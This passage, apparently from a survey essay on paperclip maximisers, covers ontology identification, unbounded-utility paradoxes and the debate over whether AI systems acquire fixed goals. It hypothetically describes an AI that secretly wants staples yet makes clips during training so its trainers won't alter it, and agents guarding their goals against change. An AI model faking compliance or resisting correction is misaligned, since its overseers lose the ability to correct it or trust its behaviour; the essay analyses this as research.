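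We would want the agent to respond as chemists did and decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. *Ontology identification* calls this the utility rebinding problem, and says there isn't yet even a candidate formula for solving it. Any formula would also have to deal with borderline cases. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same bonds but is heavier and radioactive. Arbital's definition allows any number of neutrons, so it includes carbon-14, but designers who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have made that choice.

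The same problem could arise without any new physics. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would often find more efficient ways to represent what it already knew. Each change could break a utility function that relied on the old representation. For this reason, *ontology identification* predicts that a real diamond maximiser would meet the problem long before it made any discoveries in physics.

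It suggests several approaches. The designers could restrict the agent to models that represent causes, and define diamonds as the things that cause pictures of diamonds, though a picture has many causes, including the camera. They could describe the structure of carbon abstractly, as something with six of one kind of part and bonds to four similar things, and have the agent search for that structure again whenever its model changed. Or the agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but then it would need a definition of "programmer" that still worked after its model changed.

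People can keep their goals through such changes. Steelworkers kept making steel after they learned that iron atoms have nuclei. This is good evidence that rebinding is possible, but not that it has only one right answer. *Ontology identification* compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities that make us care about people and lack others. We know a lot about chimpanzees' brains and still disagree about how much they matter.

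### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed a method for a simple class of models, each with a finite list of states, a table of how each action moves the agent between states, and a table of what the agent sees in each state.

In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor four squares long. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. Its utility function gives 1 to square 4 of the old model and 0 to the other squares, but the new model does not contain the old model's square 4.

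De Blanc looks for a translation that gives, for each new state, a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility under that distribution. He also constructs a translation in the opposite direction, and chooses the pair with which each model best simulates the other. For example, to simulate a step to the right in the new corridor, we translate the agent's position into the old model, take the step there and translate the result back. He measures how far the resulting probabilities differ from those in the model being simulated, adds up the differences for every action and for the observations, and adjusts both translations to minimise the total.

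His program produced this result:

| Square in the new corridor | Translation into the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent's goal therefore assigns a utility of 1 to the new right end and 0 to everywhere else, as most people would expect. The ends are easy to translate because the agent can detect when it has reached one. If its goal had been the second square from the left, the new square 2 would have a utility of 1 and the middle square 0.503.

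By de Blanc's own figures, his claim that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information is true at the ends of the new corridor but not in the middle. An agent that starts on the middle square ends up there only about 28% of the time, and otherwise almost always lands on a square next to it.

Several steps in the method are arbitrary. Measuring the differences in another way, or giving more weight to what the agent sees than to how it moves, might produce a different translation. De Blanc's program starts from a random point and makes small improvements, so it can stop before it finds the best solution. It found several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. The method requires both models to have the same actions and observations, and it would take too much computation for large models. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and hopes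 that others will find something better.

The main difficulty would remain even with a better search. In the old corridor, the right end was also the square three steps from the left end. Suppose the designers chose it because there is a power socket three steps from the left end. In the new corridor, the agent should then stand on square 4, but de Blanc's method sends it to square 5. We can't tell from the old utility function which square is correct, because it assigned 1 to a square but didn't include the designers' reason for choosing it.

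De Blanc points out that AIXI avoids this crisis because its set of possible percepts never changes. He rejects that solution because a reward is only a proxy for changes in the world, and the agent might manipulate it. Designers must therefore choose between a goal about percepts, which keeps its meaning but lets the agent satisfy it by faking them, and a goal about the world, which is harder to fake but may lose its meaning when the agent learns something.

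### Are paperclips hard to specify?

Some participants in online discussions have concluded that a true paperclip maximiser would be very hard to build, perhaps harder than an AI with human values. They argue that a paperclip's shape, material and ability to hold sheets of paper together are not basic features of the universe that an AI would recognise automatically. By contrast, an AI might learn about human values by studying the people who made it.

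Others reply that the only really hard part is the superintelligence. One of them offers a recipe for a paperclip: a steel wire 10 cm long and 1 mm thick, bent into half-circles from 2 to 2.5 cm, from 2.75 to 3.25 cm and from 5.25 to 5.75 cm along its length. All the bends go in the same direction and form an inward spiral.

These instructions don't work if followed literally. Each half-circle uses 0.5 cm of wire, so all three have the same width. Two bends of the same width in the same direction bring the wire back to the line it started on, so the second bend would end inside the first straight section. An inward spiral needs the bends to get narrower. A person would understand the intent and make a paperclip anyway, but a machine that maximised the number of objects meeting the description could not make any, because no such object is possible.

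The recipe would be easy to correct, so the mistake doesn't show that paperclips need a long definition. The recipe also uses the words "wire", "steel" and "centimetre", which have to refer to something in the agent's model, and this matters more than the length of the definition. Diamond can be defined in one sentence, but nobody knows how to connect that definition to an arbitrary model.

The two sides also mean different things by success. One defender of the easy view uses "paperclipper" for any AI that fills the universe with copies of something. The leading sceptic agrees that this would be easier to build than an AI with human values, and objects only to the claim about paperclips in particular. The goal's stability doesn't depend on whether the objects are real paperclips. An agent that made some odd wire shape for ever would have a fixed goal, provided its definition of the shape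 kept the same meaning as its model of the world changed.

A goal in pure mathematics, such as finding a proof of a given theorem, comes closer to avoiding the problem, because new physics can't change what counts as a valid proof. But one of the sceptics points out that an agent with this goal would still need to run its hardware and decide what to do when it didn't have time to finish a proof.

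The claim that paperclips are harder to specify than human values seems weak. A definition of "paperclip" can leave out many borderline cases, such as clips with an unusual bend, without doing much harm, but a specification of human values that left out unusual people would be disastrous.

### A learned concept of a paperclip

Understanding a concept doesn't make it part of an agent's utility function. An AI can learn to recognise paperclips from examples, perhaps without anyone writing a definition, and a very capable one would surely understand the word better than its designers do. Somebody still has to find the concept in the agent's model and connect the utility function to it, which is Hibbard's matching problem again.

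Suppose they succeed, and the learned concept misjudges only one of a billion possible designs for small metal objects, a speck of foil that it accepts as a paperclip. If the designers test the concept on a thousand designs chosen at random, they have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the mistake. Now suppose a gram of metal is enough for one real clip or a million specks. An agent that compares all billion designs will choose the specks every time. The concept's average accuracy doesn't help, because the agent looks for the highest-scoring design rather than choosing at random, and a mistake that makes paperclips seem to need very little metal will score highest.

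The agent could also exploit a concept that contained no outright mistakes. A gram of iron contains about 10²² atoms. If a clip made of a million atoms counts as a paperclip, a gram could make about 10¹⁶ of them. Even if each tiny clip lasted only a second, a full-sized clip made from that gram would have to last about 300 million years to match their total in clip-seconds. If the designers set a minimum size, the agent would make clips of exactly that size from the least material that the concept allowed.

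If the concept applies to camera images, the agent can satisfy it with photographs of paperclips. If it applies to objects in the agent's model of the world, those objects may disappear when the model changes. The designers could retrain the concept on the new model, but someone would have to label new examples, and those labels would then determine what counted as a paperclip.

One participant in the dispute over specification proposes a stricter rule, which starts with a million paperclips from different manufacturers and keeps the 10,000 most alike. Something then counts as a paperclip only if, in every respect the agent can measure, it is closer to one of those clips than some other clip in the collection is. This would exclude the foil speck and the microscopic clips. It would also exclude many real paperclips, which is acceptable.

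The agent's rule for what counts as a paperclip depends on what it can measure. Suppose it later learns to measure the proportions of iron isotopes (atoms of iron with different numbers of neutrons). All the sample clips came from ore mined on Earth, and iron from a distant star might have different proportions. If the agent adds this measurement to its rule, clips made from that iron don't count, and most of the universe becomes useless to it. If it leaves the measurement out, those clips count, but so might anything else that differs from a paperclip only in ways the rule doesn't measure.

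## Is the expected number of paperclips always well defined?

Even if the designers define "paperclip" precisely enough that every outcome contains a definite number of them, the agent still has to average those numbers over all possible outcomes. For some lotteries, that average is infinite.

### A ticket with no fair price

A trader offers the agent a ticket and will toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays 2 clips if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and in general 2ⁿ clips if on toss n, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. This is the St Petersburg lottery, with clips in place of the usual money. The expected number of clips is:

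½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit, although the ticket always yields a finite number of clips and has a 7/8 chance of yielding 8 or fewer.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, mention a variant called the Petrograd gamble, which adds one unit to every prize. The Petrograd ticket gives more clips however the coin lands, but both tickets have an infinite expected number of clips, so an agent that looks only at the expected number is indifferent between them. It is also indifferent between having a ticket and having a one-in-a-million chance of one, since a millionth of infinity is still infinite.

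A more refined kind of infinite number would not fix this, as Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects*. If the trader stopped after n tosses and paid nothing for a run of n tails, the ticket would be worth exactly n clips. The full ticket pays at least as much in every case and sometimes more, so it is worth more than n clips, whatever n is. But the ticket always pays a finite number of clips, so a certain prize worth more than every finite number of clips is sure to be better than what the ticket pays, and is therefore worth more than the ticket. No certain prize, real or imaginary, could be exactly as good as the ticket.

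### What the axioms allow

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many possible prizes, so it doesn't apply to this ticket. The average of finitely many finite numbers is always finite, so an agent can satisfy all four axioms with an unbounded utility function (one with no upper limit).

Problems arise when we extend the axioms to lotteries with infinitely many possible prizes. The four axioms don't fully determine how an agent ranks such a lottery against its prizes, so we also need a dominance principle: if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens, the agent likes A at least as much as B. Under these assumptions, an agent whose utility is linear in the number of paperclips violates continuity.

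The agent prefers the ticket to one clip and one clip to none. Continuity therefore requires some probability p at which a chance p of the ticket, and otherwise nothing, is exactly as good as one clip. Suppose p is 0.001. If the trader stopped after 2,000 tosses, the ticket would be worth 2,000 clips, and a 0.001 chance of it would be worth 2 clips. A 0.001 chance of the full ticket is at least as good as that, so it is better than one clip. The same argument works for any p above zero if we allow enough tosses. Beckstead and Thomas trace this conflict with continuity back at least to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1965.

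Risk aversion alone doesn't prevent infinite expected utility. If an agent's utility is the square root of the number of clips, the original ticket has an expected utility of about 2.4, about the same as 6 clips for certain. But the trader can change the prizes to 4ⁿ clips, which have utility 2ⁿ, and the expected utility is infinite again. For any utility function without an upper limit, some list of prizes grows fast enough to make the expected utility infinite. An agent that satisfies dominance and all four axioms over every such lottery must therefore have a bounded utility function.

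### Paying for nothing

Russell and Isaacs also show how an agent can lose by valuing these tickets so highly. Suppose it holds ticket A, and somebody across town offers to exchange it for 100 clips and ticket B, an equivalent ticket that depends on a different coin. The journey uses up 50 clips. The agent prefers B plus 50 clips to A, so it goes.

When the agent arrives, it learns that B's coin landed heads on the fourth toss, which makes B worth 16 clips. It can now exchange A for 116 clips, but it refuses, as it would have for any outcome of B, because it values A above any finite number of clips. It goes home with 50 fewer clips than it had before.

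An agent that foresees this will stay at home. But suppose that at another meeting it would learn A's prize, and could then give up A and 100 clips for B. It knows that it would accept, because A's prize will be finite. Before the meeting, the trade seems bad, so the agent gives up 50 clips to avoid going. A resolute agent would instead go and refuse the trade. Russell and Isaacs think that resolute choice amounts to giving up on decision theory for every decision except the choice of a plan.

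They attribute the problem to a violation of the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if you like A at least as much as B in every case on a list that covers all the possibilities, you should like A at least as much overall, even if the list is infinite. The version for finite lists is closely related to independence, and they argue that the same reasons support the finite and infinite versions.

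The principle excludes any lottery that is better than all its own prizes. If a St Petersburg ticket were better than each of its prizes, the agent would gain by replacing every prize with a new St Petersburg ticket. But the resulting lottery gives the same chance of each number of clips as the original ticket, so the ticket would have to be better than itself.

Some preferences that violate continuity satisfy the principle. For example, an agent might maximise a bounded function of the number of clips and use staples only to break ties. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that the preferences that satisfy the principle can be represented by lists of bounded utilities in order of priority. Utility that is linear in an unlimited number of clips doesn't satisfy it.

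In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane use a different definition of coherence, from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. They find that a coherent agent that gives St Petersburg tickets infinite value can't be indifferent between equivalent ones. Its preferences would have to depend on which coin the trader tossed as well as on the probabilities, so they would no longer be preferences over lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

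### A lottery that is better than itself

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assuming that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. He shows that no agent can meet all of these conditions:

- **Antisymmetry:** it never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Unbounded utilities:** there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before.
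- **Dominance:** if it prefers each lottery on one list to the matching lottery on another, it prefers a mixture of the first list to a mixture of the second with the same probabilities.

Suppose a lottery pays the prizes in the table below, and the trader offers to replace each prize with a fair coin toss between nothing and a larger prize.

| Probability | Prize in clips | Replacement | Average of the replacement |
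|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 or 3 | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0 or 9 | 4.5 |
| 1/16 | 9 | 0 or 27 | 13.5 |
| … | … | … | … |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than the original. But the new lottery pays nothing with probability 1/2, 1 clip with probability 1/4, 3 clips with probability 1/8, 9 clips with probability 1/16 and so on. These are the same payoffs and probabilities as in the original lottery, so the agent prefers the lottery to itself.

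The contradiction gets worse if outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad. Suppose an agent counts each clip as +1 and each staple as −1, and a lottery pays +1, −3, +9, −27, ... with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, .... If we pair the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair adds a negative amount to the expected value, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. If we instead count the first prize on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first prize and every pair add a positive amount, so the lottery seems better than nothing.

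This version assumes only a very weak dominance principle, that a mixture of lotteries that are each better than some outcome is better than that outcome. Christiano suggests that people who insist on such preferences should perhaps stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. A pure paperclip maximiser avoids this version, because the number of clips can't be negative, but it still faces the first one.

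### Infinite expectations from ordinary beliefs

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows that an agent's own beliefs can produce the same problem as the St Petersburg lottery. The agent can therefore face the problem even if it is never offered the lottery, whose prizes no real trader could pay out in full.

His agent gives some weight to every hypothesis that fits the observations so far and can be expressed as a computer program. AIXI does something similar, halving a program's weight for every extra bit of length. But a slightly longer program can describe a vastly larger number. Changing "10^10" to "10^10^10" takes three more characters, or 24 bits at 8 bits each, which divides the weight by about 17 million, while the number grows from ten billion to a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

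De Blanc numbers all programs and considers the largest number that any of the first j eventually outputs. As j increases, this maximum repeatedly overtakes any function that a computer can calculate. De Blanc turns each program that outputs such a maximum into a hypothesis that fits the agent's past observations and predicts at least that much utility, positive or negative. The weights of these hypotheses shrink no faster than some computable function of j. Utility times weight is therefore at least 1 in absolute value for infinitely many hypotheses, so the sum never settles on a finite value.

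de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and compare policies. It assumes that:

- the agent gives every computable environment a positive weight, with a computable lower limit on those weights
- utility depends only on the infinite sequence of percepts
- a program can find finite sequences of percepts that guarantee as much utility as we like.

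Then every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If utility can't be negative, as with a number of clips, expected utility is infinite for every policy, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer running the press to melting down its stock.

De Blanc calls the assumption about percepts perhaps the most philosophically questionable. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. The theorem covers an agent that maximises the reading on a clip counter that can show any number, but not an agent that cares about clips in the world. The argument probably extends to the second agent if its hypotheses are programs that describe worlds and it can count the clips in each world, since a program that describes an enormous number of clips needn't be longer than one that describes an enormous reading.

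### Restricting what the agent believes

The agent could keep its linear utility function if its beliefs excluded lotteries like these. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) shows how the standard representation theorems can allow unbounded utility and any probability distribution with a finite average. For example, if the prize of 2ⁿ clips had a probability of 1/4ⁿ instead of 1/2ⁿ, the expected number of clips would be ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is 1.

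An agent with such beliefs can still have a finite expected number of clips after it learns something new. If it observes something to which it gave a probability of 0.01, its expected number of clips can rise to at most 100 times what it was. But it must treat enormous outcomes as much less likely than their simplicity would suggest. In the discussion below Christiano's post, some participants consider a "leverage penalty", which reduces the probability of a hypothesis according to how much would depend on the agent if it were true. Others reply that this could make it unlikely that one factory decides the fate of a vast number of clips, but not that the universe contains a vast number of factories, each making its own decisions.

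A simpler restriction is to assume that the universe is finite. If the agent is certain there can never be more than 10⁸⁰ clips, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, a St Petersburg ticket capped at that number has an expected value of only about 267 clips. But if the agent gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to a universe with no such limit, where the trader could pay in full, the expected number is infinite again. If it gives that possibility zero probability, no observation can change its mind, just as the diamond maximiser without a hypothesis about nuclei could never discover them.

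Alternatively, the agent could ignore any outcome with a probability below one in a million. It would then count only the first 19 prizes of the St Petersburg lottery and value the ticket at 19 clips. Such an agent violates independence. Suppose lottery A gives a 1-in-100,000 chance of 10 million clips, for an average of 100, and B gives 50 clips for certain. The agent prefers A. Now suppose it has only a 1% chance of getting the lottery it chooses. The chance of the 10 million clips falls to one in 10 million, so the agent ignores them and prefers B.

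Beckstead and Thomas point out that this rule also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If 10 million different numbers of clips are equally likely, every outcome falls below the threshold and the agent ignores them all. They suggest ignoring only the best and worst extremes of each lottery, except to break ties. But then 10⁸⁰ clips with a probability just below the threshold are no better than one clip with a probability just above it.

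### Discounting

Discounting solves the problem only if it limits total utility, as it does in the goal-preservation theorem, where each step's utility has an upper limit. If a single step can bring any number of clips, discounting doesn't help. With γ = 0.9, a St Petersburg gamble that delivers its clips tomorrow still has infinite expected value.

The ticket would have a finite value if larger prizes took longer to arrive. If the agent received the prize of 2ⁿ clips after n steps, the ticket would be worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which is 9. But if a factory's output grows by 20% per step, its discounted output grows by 8% per step, and the total is infinite even without a lottery. Even where discounting makes the total finite, it changes the goal by making clips in the distant future almost worthless.

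### An agent that nearly has enough

The most direct remedy is to bound the utility function itself. Let N be the number of clips in millions, and let:

u(N) = N/(N + 10)

More clips are always better, but utility never reaches 1.

| Clips | Utility | Gain from another 10 million clips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 million | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1 billion | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 1 trillion | 0.99999 | 0.0000000001 |

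An agent that starts with nothing values the St Petersburg ticket at about 23 clips. It also prefers the Petrograd ticket, because each of that ticket's prizes has a slightly higher utility.

With a trillion clips, this agent is nearly indifferent to making more, but it won't necessarily stop. If it cares about nothing else, even a minute gain is a reason to build another factory, as long as doing so doesn't endanger the clips it already has. Its near-indifference does change how much risk it will accept.

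Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by 10 in exchange for reducing the probability of getting them by 0.1%, then makes the same offer again and again. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

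They show that any way of ranking such prospects must have one of three unattractive properties:

- **Recklessness:** giving up any certain gain, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- **Timidity:** sometimes passing up an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** preferring A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

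An expected-utility maximiser has transitive preferences, so it must be reckless if its utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Suppose the devil first offers a guaranteed 10 million clips, then a series of 50,000 trades. Each trade multiplies the number of clips on offer by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999, so the expected number grows by a factor of 9.99. An agent whose utility is linear in clips accepts every trade and almost certainly ends up with nothing. The agent with the bounded function accepts three trades, which gives it a 99.7% chance of 10 billion clips. It refuses the fourth, and would refuse it for any number of clips.

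The choices of an agent with bounded utility may depend, strangely, on clips that it can't affect. Suppose it can have 10 million clips for certain or a 50% chance of 40 million. If there are no other clips, the certain option has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.4, so the agent takes the certain clips. If there are already a trillion clips in a distant galaxy, its utility function is almost a straight line over the relevant range, so the agent takes the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas describe more extreme cases of this dependence.

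They also show that an agent with bounded utility can still favour long shots. Suppose the agent believes it has a trillion clips but sees a 1-in-100,000 chance that its records are false and it has none. It can choose an option that makes 10 million clips if the records are true, or one that makes 1,000 clips if they are false. The first option adds about 0.0000000001 to its expected utility, and the second adds about ten times as much. The agent therefore chooses the second option, even though it will almost certainly produce no clips.

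An agent with unbounded utility may also pursue infinite gains that are very unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite gain, however small, to any finite gain. A paperclip maximiser like this might spend nearly all its resources looking for a way to make infinitely many clips, and continue until it was completely certain that none existed.

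Russell and Isaacs are unsure whether to accept bounded utility. They discuss a Methuselah who prefers any nonzero chance of extending his life, however small, to a certain dollar, as long as the extension is long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but they require an unbounded utility function.

### Which paperclip maximisers are coherent?

A paperclip maximiser with a bounded utility function can satisfy all four axioms and the Countable Sure Thing Principle, whatever probabilities it assigns. One with a linear utility function can be coherent only if every option it considers has a finite expected number of clips. LessWrong's definition, which is linear in clip-seconds and has no discount factor, therefore doesn't guarantee a coherent agent. If such an agent gives weight to every computable hypothesis in the way de Blanc describes, and his argument extends to clips in the world,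 all its options have the same infinite value, so it can't use its goal to choose between them.

An agent that is still learning its goal can have this problem because of a possibility it considers unlikely. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that its designers want the bounded function and 0.1% sure that they want the linear one. If it averages the two, weighted by these probabilities, the result is unbounded, because a thousandth of an unbounded function is still unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

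Designers who choose a bounded function still have to decide where it levels off. If we replace the 10 in the formula with 100, the agent accepts a fourth trade from the devil before it stops. Both agents want as many paperclips as possible, so that goal doesn't determine which number to use.

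## Why would an AI system acquire a fixed goal in the first place?

The theorem on goal preservation assumes an agent that already has a utility function and uses it to judge every change to itself. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) called a system with this structure a wrapper-mind in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*. That year he also asked other writers on AI why anyone expected such systems to appear. He granted that an agent with a fixed goal will avoid influences that would change it, but that doesn't explain how the agent came to have a fixed goal.

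### One goal around everything else

A wrapper-mind has a single terminal goal that sits outside all its abilities and determines which of them it uses and when. Nothing the system learns or does while using those abilities can change the goal.

Suppose a paperclip wrapper-mind enters a chess tournament because the prize money would buy steel. Its goal explains why it entered but doesn't help it choose moves, so any win would come from its skill at chess. Likewise, its success at proving theorems or predicting what people will do would come from its skill at those tasks. The abilities that make the system powerful are separate from the wrapper, and nostalgebraist sees no reason to think they need one.

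His main evidence is humans, who became far more capable than other apes without running their lives by a fixed goal. Our goals change, and we often welcome the change, whereas a wrapper-mind would try to prevent it. We can also plan across very different areas of life without having one purpose behind all our plans. For example, somebody might win a chess tournament, rent a car with the prize money and drive to the supermarket for milk.

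This shows that a mind can reach human ability without a fixed goal. It is weaker evidence about a machine that can rewrite itself, because people can't simply edit their motives, even when they would like to.

An AI without the wrapper might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion, as nostalgebraist says he is. In the discussion below the wrapper-mind post, Donald Hobson objects that most changeable goals are not like that. He imagines a paperclip maximiser that will switch to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat.

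Whether this machine would resist the switch depends on its design, as it did for the agent that learned its designers' wishes. If seeing a walrus would replace its utility function, the machine has a reason to keep walruses away from its camera. If one unchanging function counts clips made before the sighting and staples made after it, and both are equally easy to make, the machine has no such reason. An observer might be unable to tell the two designs apart until the machine had a chance to avoid a walrus.

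### Alice and the werewolf

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered this question by saying that goals don't have to start out stable. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf with very different goals at every full moon. Once human Alice is capable enough, she will want to chain the werewolf up, brainwash it or cure herself. Or the two might agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals, so that neither wastes effort undoing the other's work.

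Suppose a machine's goal on odd days is to maximise the total number of clips after 20 days, and its goal on even days is to maximise the total number of staples. Its factory starts out ready to make clips. It can make 10 million of either in a day, but each refit loses half a day's output.

| What the machine does | Clips (millions) | Staples (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows each day's goal | 55 | 50 |
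| Locks in the clip goal on day 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Locks in the staple goal on day 2 | 10 | 185 |
| Refits once, after day 10 | 100 | 95 |

Refitting once serves both goals better than refitting daily, and each goal would be served better still if it replaced the other. Every day, the machine therefore has a reason to become more stable, but the goal it would keep depends on whether the day is odd or even. Bensinger can use this to explain why the machine would become stable without assuming that it already is.

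The explanation also assumes that each goal concerns what happens after the machine stops holding it, unlike the goals of the agent that wanted clips on Monday and staples on Tuesday. The machine must also foresee that its goal will change, and be able to prevent it. And it must not want to defer to its later goals. A young person who expects to want different things at 60 may still prefer to let their older self decide. So the argument is strongest for a capable agent whose temporary goals all extend far into the future and don't include deferring to later ones.

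Bensinger's argument also doesn't determine which goal survives. In the table, the clip goal has the first chance to take over only because day 1 is odd-numbered. Human Alice may well beat the werewolf because she has about 29 days in every 30 to buy a chain, whatever the merits of her goals.

A compromise can also take different forms. If the merged machine values the sum of clips and staples, it will never refit the factory, because making only clips yields the most items, 200 million. If it values the product of the two numbers, it will refit once, after day 10, because making 100 million clips and 95 million staples gives the highest product. Both are fixed goals, but a machine with the staple goal would accept only the second.

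A system without a fixed goal could also build another system that has one. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on nostalgebraist's post, thinks it would eventually be a good idea for people, or AIs with human-like values, to build wrapper-minds to manage the universe, because they would use its resources most efficiently. Another commenter, interstice, replies that a civilisation of human-like AIs might reach an equally efficient result by bargaining. An observer could then describe the civilisation as maximising something, although no member had that goal. Bargaining might also be safer, because a small mistake in a wrapper-mind's utility function could destroy everything of value.

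### Values for particular situations

Bensinger compares an unstable agent to a group of agents with different utility functions. Quintin Pope thinks a learning system is more like a person, with a wide range of values that depend strongly on the situation. Training strengthens the computations that proved useful in the situations the system encountered, and some of those computations amount to values.

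Alex Turner, who comments as TurnTrout, defends a similar view called shard theory in the discussion of wrapper-minds. He describes a parent who claims to love their child unconditionally, then learns of a machine that could turn the child's brain into Napoleon's and realises that they wouldn't love the result in the same way. Turner would say that the parent's value was only ever active in certain circumstances, and that the parent now describes it more accurately but hasn't changed it.

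According to Pope, a system like this can have good reason to acquire new values. Suppose your values are "don't steal", "don't kill" and "be nice", and you have to choose a charity. Your values hardly help you choose. Utilitarianism, the view that you should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, is more useful here, but it also applies to stealing and killing, where it may conflict with the values you already have. You can look for these conflicts, then amend utilitarianism, restrict it to questions like the choice of a charity, or reject it. Pope thinks this is roughly what we call moral philosophy, and that most systems capable of learning values would do something similar.

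The usual argument for goal preservation doesn't rule out adopting a new value this way, because it assumes a utility function that already ranks every outcome. You had no ranking of charities to protect, and you used your old values to choose the new one and limit its scope.

Pope thinks that if the parts of such a system were rational enough, they would agree on a joint policy, and the whole system would act as if it had a utility function. In a comment on the wrapper-mind post, he writes that for humans this function would reflect a negotiated balance among all our values rather than one narrow aim. The balance might become permanent if the system stopped encountering situations its values didn't cover, but it would be much more complicated than a count of paperclips.

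### Does training remove competing drives?

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* accepts that many systems go through a stage like the one Pope describes, but argues that training pushes them beyond it. The argument covers any process that repeatedly makes small changes to a system to improve its score on some measure, R. Evolution and the usual way of training neural networks are both examples.

A system in a narrow environment, such as a pocket calculator, can score well with a few good habits and needs no goal. But if training moves a system between many complex environments, some of them entirely new, any fixed set of habits will fail to produce a high R in at least one of them. The system can do well in all of them only if it represents R and pursues it directly.

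Training would then remove other drives. Suppose R counts the clips a machine makes, and the machine has also acquired a drive to polish its tools. Polishing uses 10 units of energy a day, and making the day's clips takes 85. When the machine has 100 units, it can do both, so training doesn't weaken the drive to polish. When it has only 90, polishing leaves too little energy for the clips, so the machine's score falls and training weakens the drive. By this reasoning, frequent shortages in training would leave a machine that pursues only R.

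The essay predicts that training will move systems toward being perfect wrapper-minds, but says the process may stop halfway, as it did with humans.

A critic in the exchange below the essay points out that a system can want something other than R and still score well. For example, a machine that wants staples might realise that its trainers will alter it if it makes too few clips. It would then make clips throughout training, exactly as a machine that wants clips would, so their scores could not be used to distinguish them. Even if training did produce a single fixed goal, that goal might not be R.

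The critic also suspects that the argument is circular. Whenever a trained system doesn't pursue R, a defender can reply that its training wasn't varied enough. The claim is then only that training varied enough to produce a pursuer of R will produce one.

In reply, the defender says that a general intelligence must be able to invent new habits when it meets something unfamiliar, and that training will aim this ability at R. But the ability could be a tool that serves the system's various values. Human planning seems to work this way. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, yet we use our planning ability to pursue almost any goal, including avoiding having children. This is the best-known case of strong optimisation for one objective producing a general intelligence, and that intelligence has many drives. A single case can't settle what machine training would do, but the defender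 needs a reason to expect a different result.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests a more direct link between training and goals. If a goal is just a pattern in a system's behaviour, then the reward function seems to determine the goal of a system trained with rewards (reinforcement learning). For example, some game-playing programs move in circles indefinitely to collect points instead of playing as their designers intended. But under this definition, the machine that makes clips while secretly wanting staples has clips as its goal until it stops making them. Its past behaviour is not enough to predict whether it will stop.

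### Can a reasoner reject its own goal?

Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that even a system that starts with a single goal might abandon it through reasoning. He objects that the usual argument for goal preservation wrongly treats the goal as separate from the agent's understanding of the world.

He argues, in part, that what an agent learns can change what its goal means, as in an ontology shift. He takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether a bent wire still counts as a paperclip once the agent has used up all the paper and all the people to make more paperclips.

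Totschnig considers his other argument incontrovertible. He argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. He holds that a goal has force only because it serves some further value, so an AI told to make paperclips will want to know what they are good for. It will adopt the goal only if the goal seems valid by the values it recognises. He expects this whether values come from objective facts, from reason, from the agent's evolution or from its own will. He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip AI, but can't hope to keep a human-level or superhuman AI under our control.

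The standard reply is that an agent needs a motive to change its goal, and being able to reflect on the goal doesn't give it one. Dung grants that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it morally ought to do. But if it wants only paperclips, it has no reason to act on the answer, since adopting a better goal would usually mean fewer paperclips.

Some philosophers believe that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation with it. Dung argues that this wouldn't protect us from a dangerous machine. If a machine told us that killing was wrong and then killed us all to make paperclips, these philosophers would conclude only that its moral judgement hadn't been sincere.

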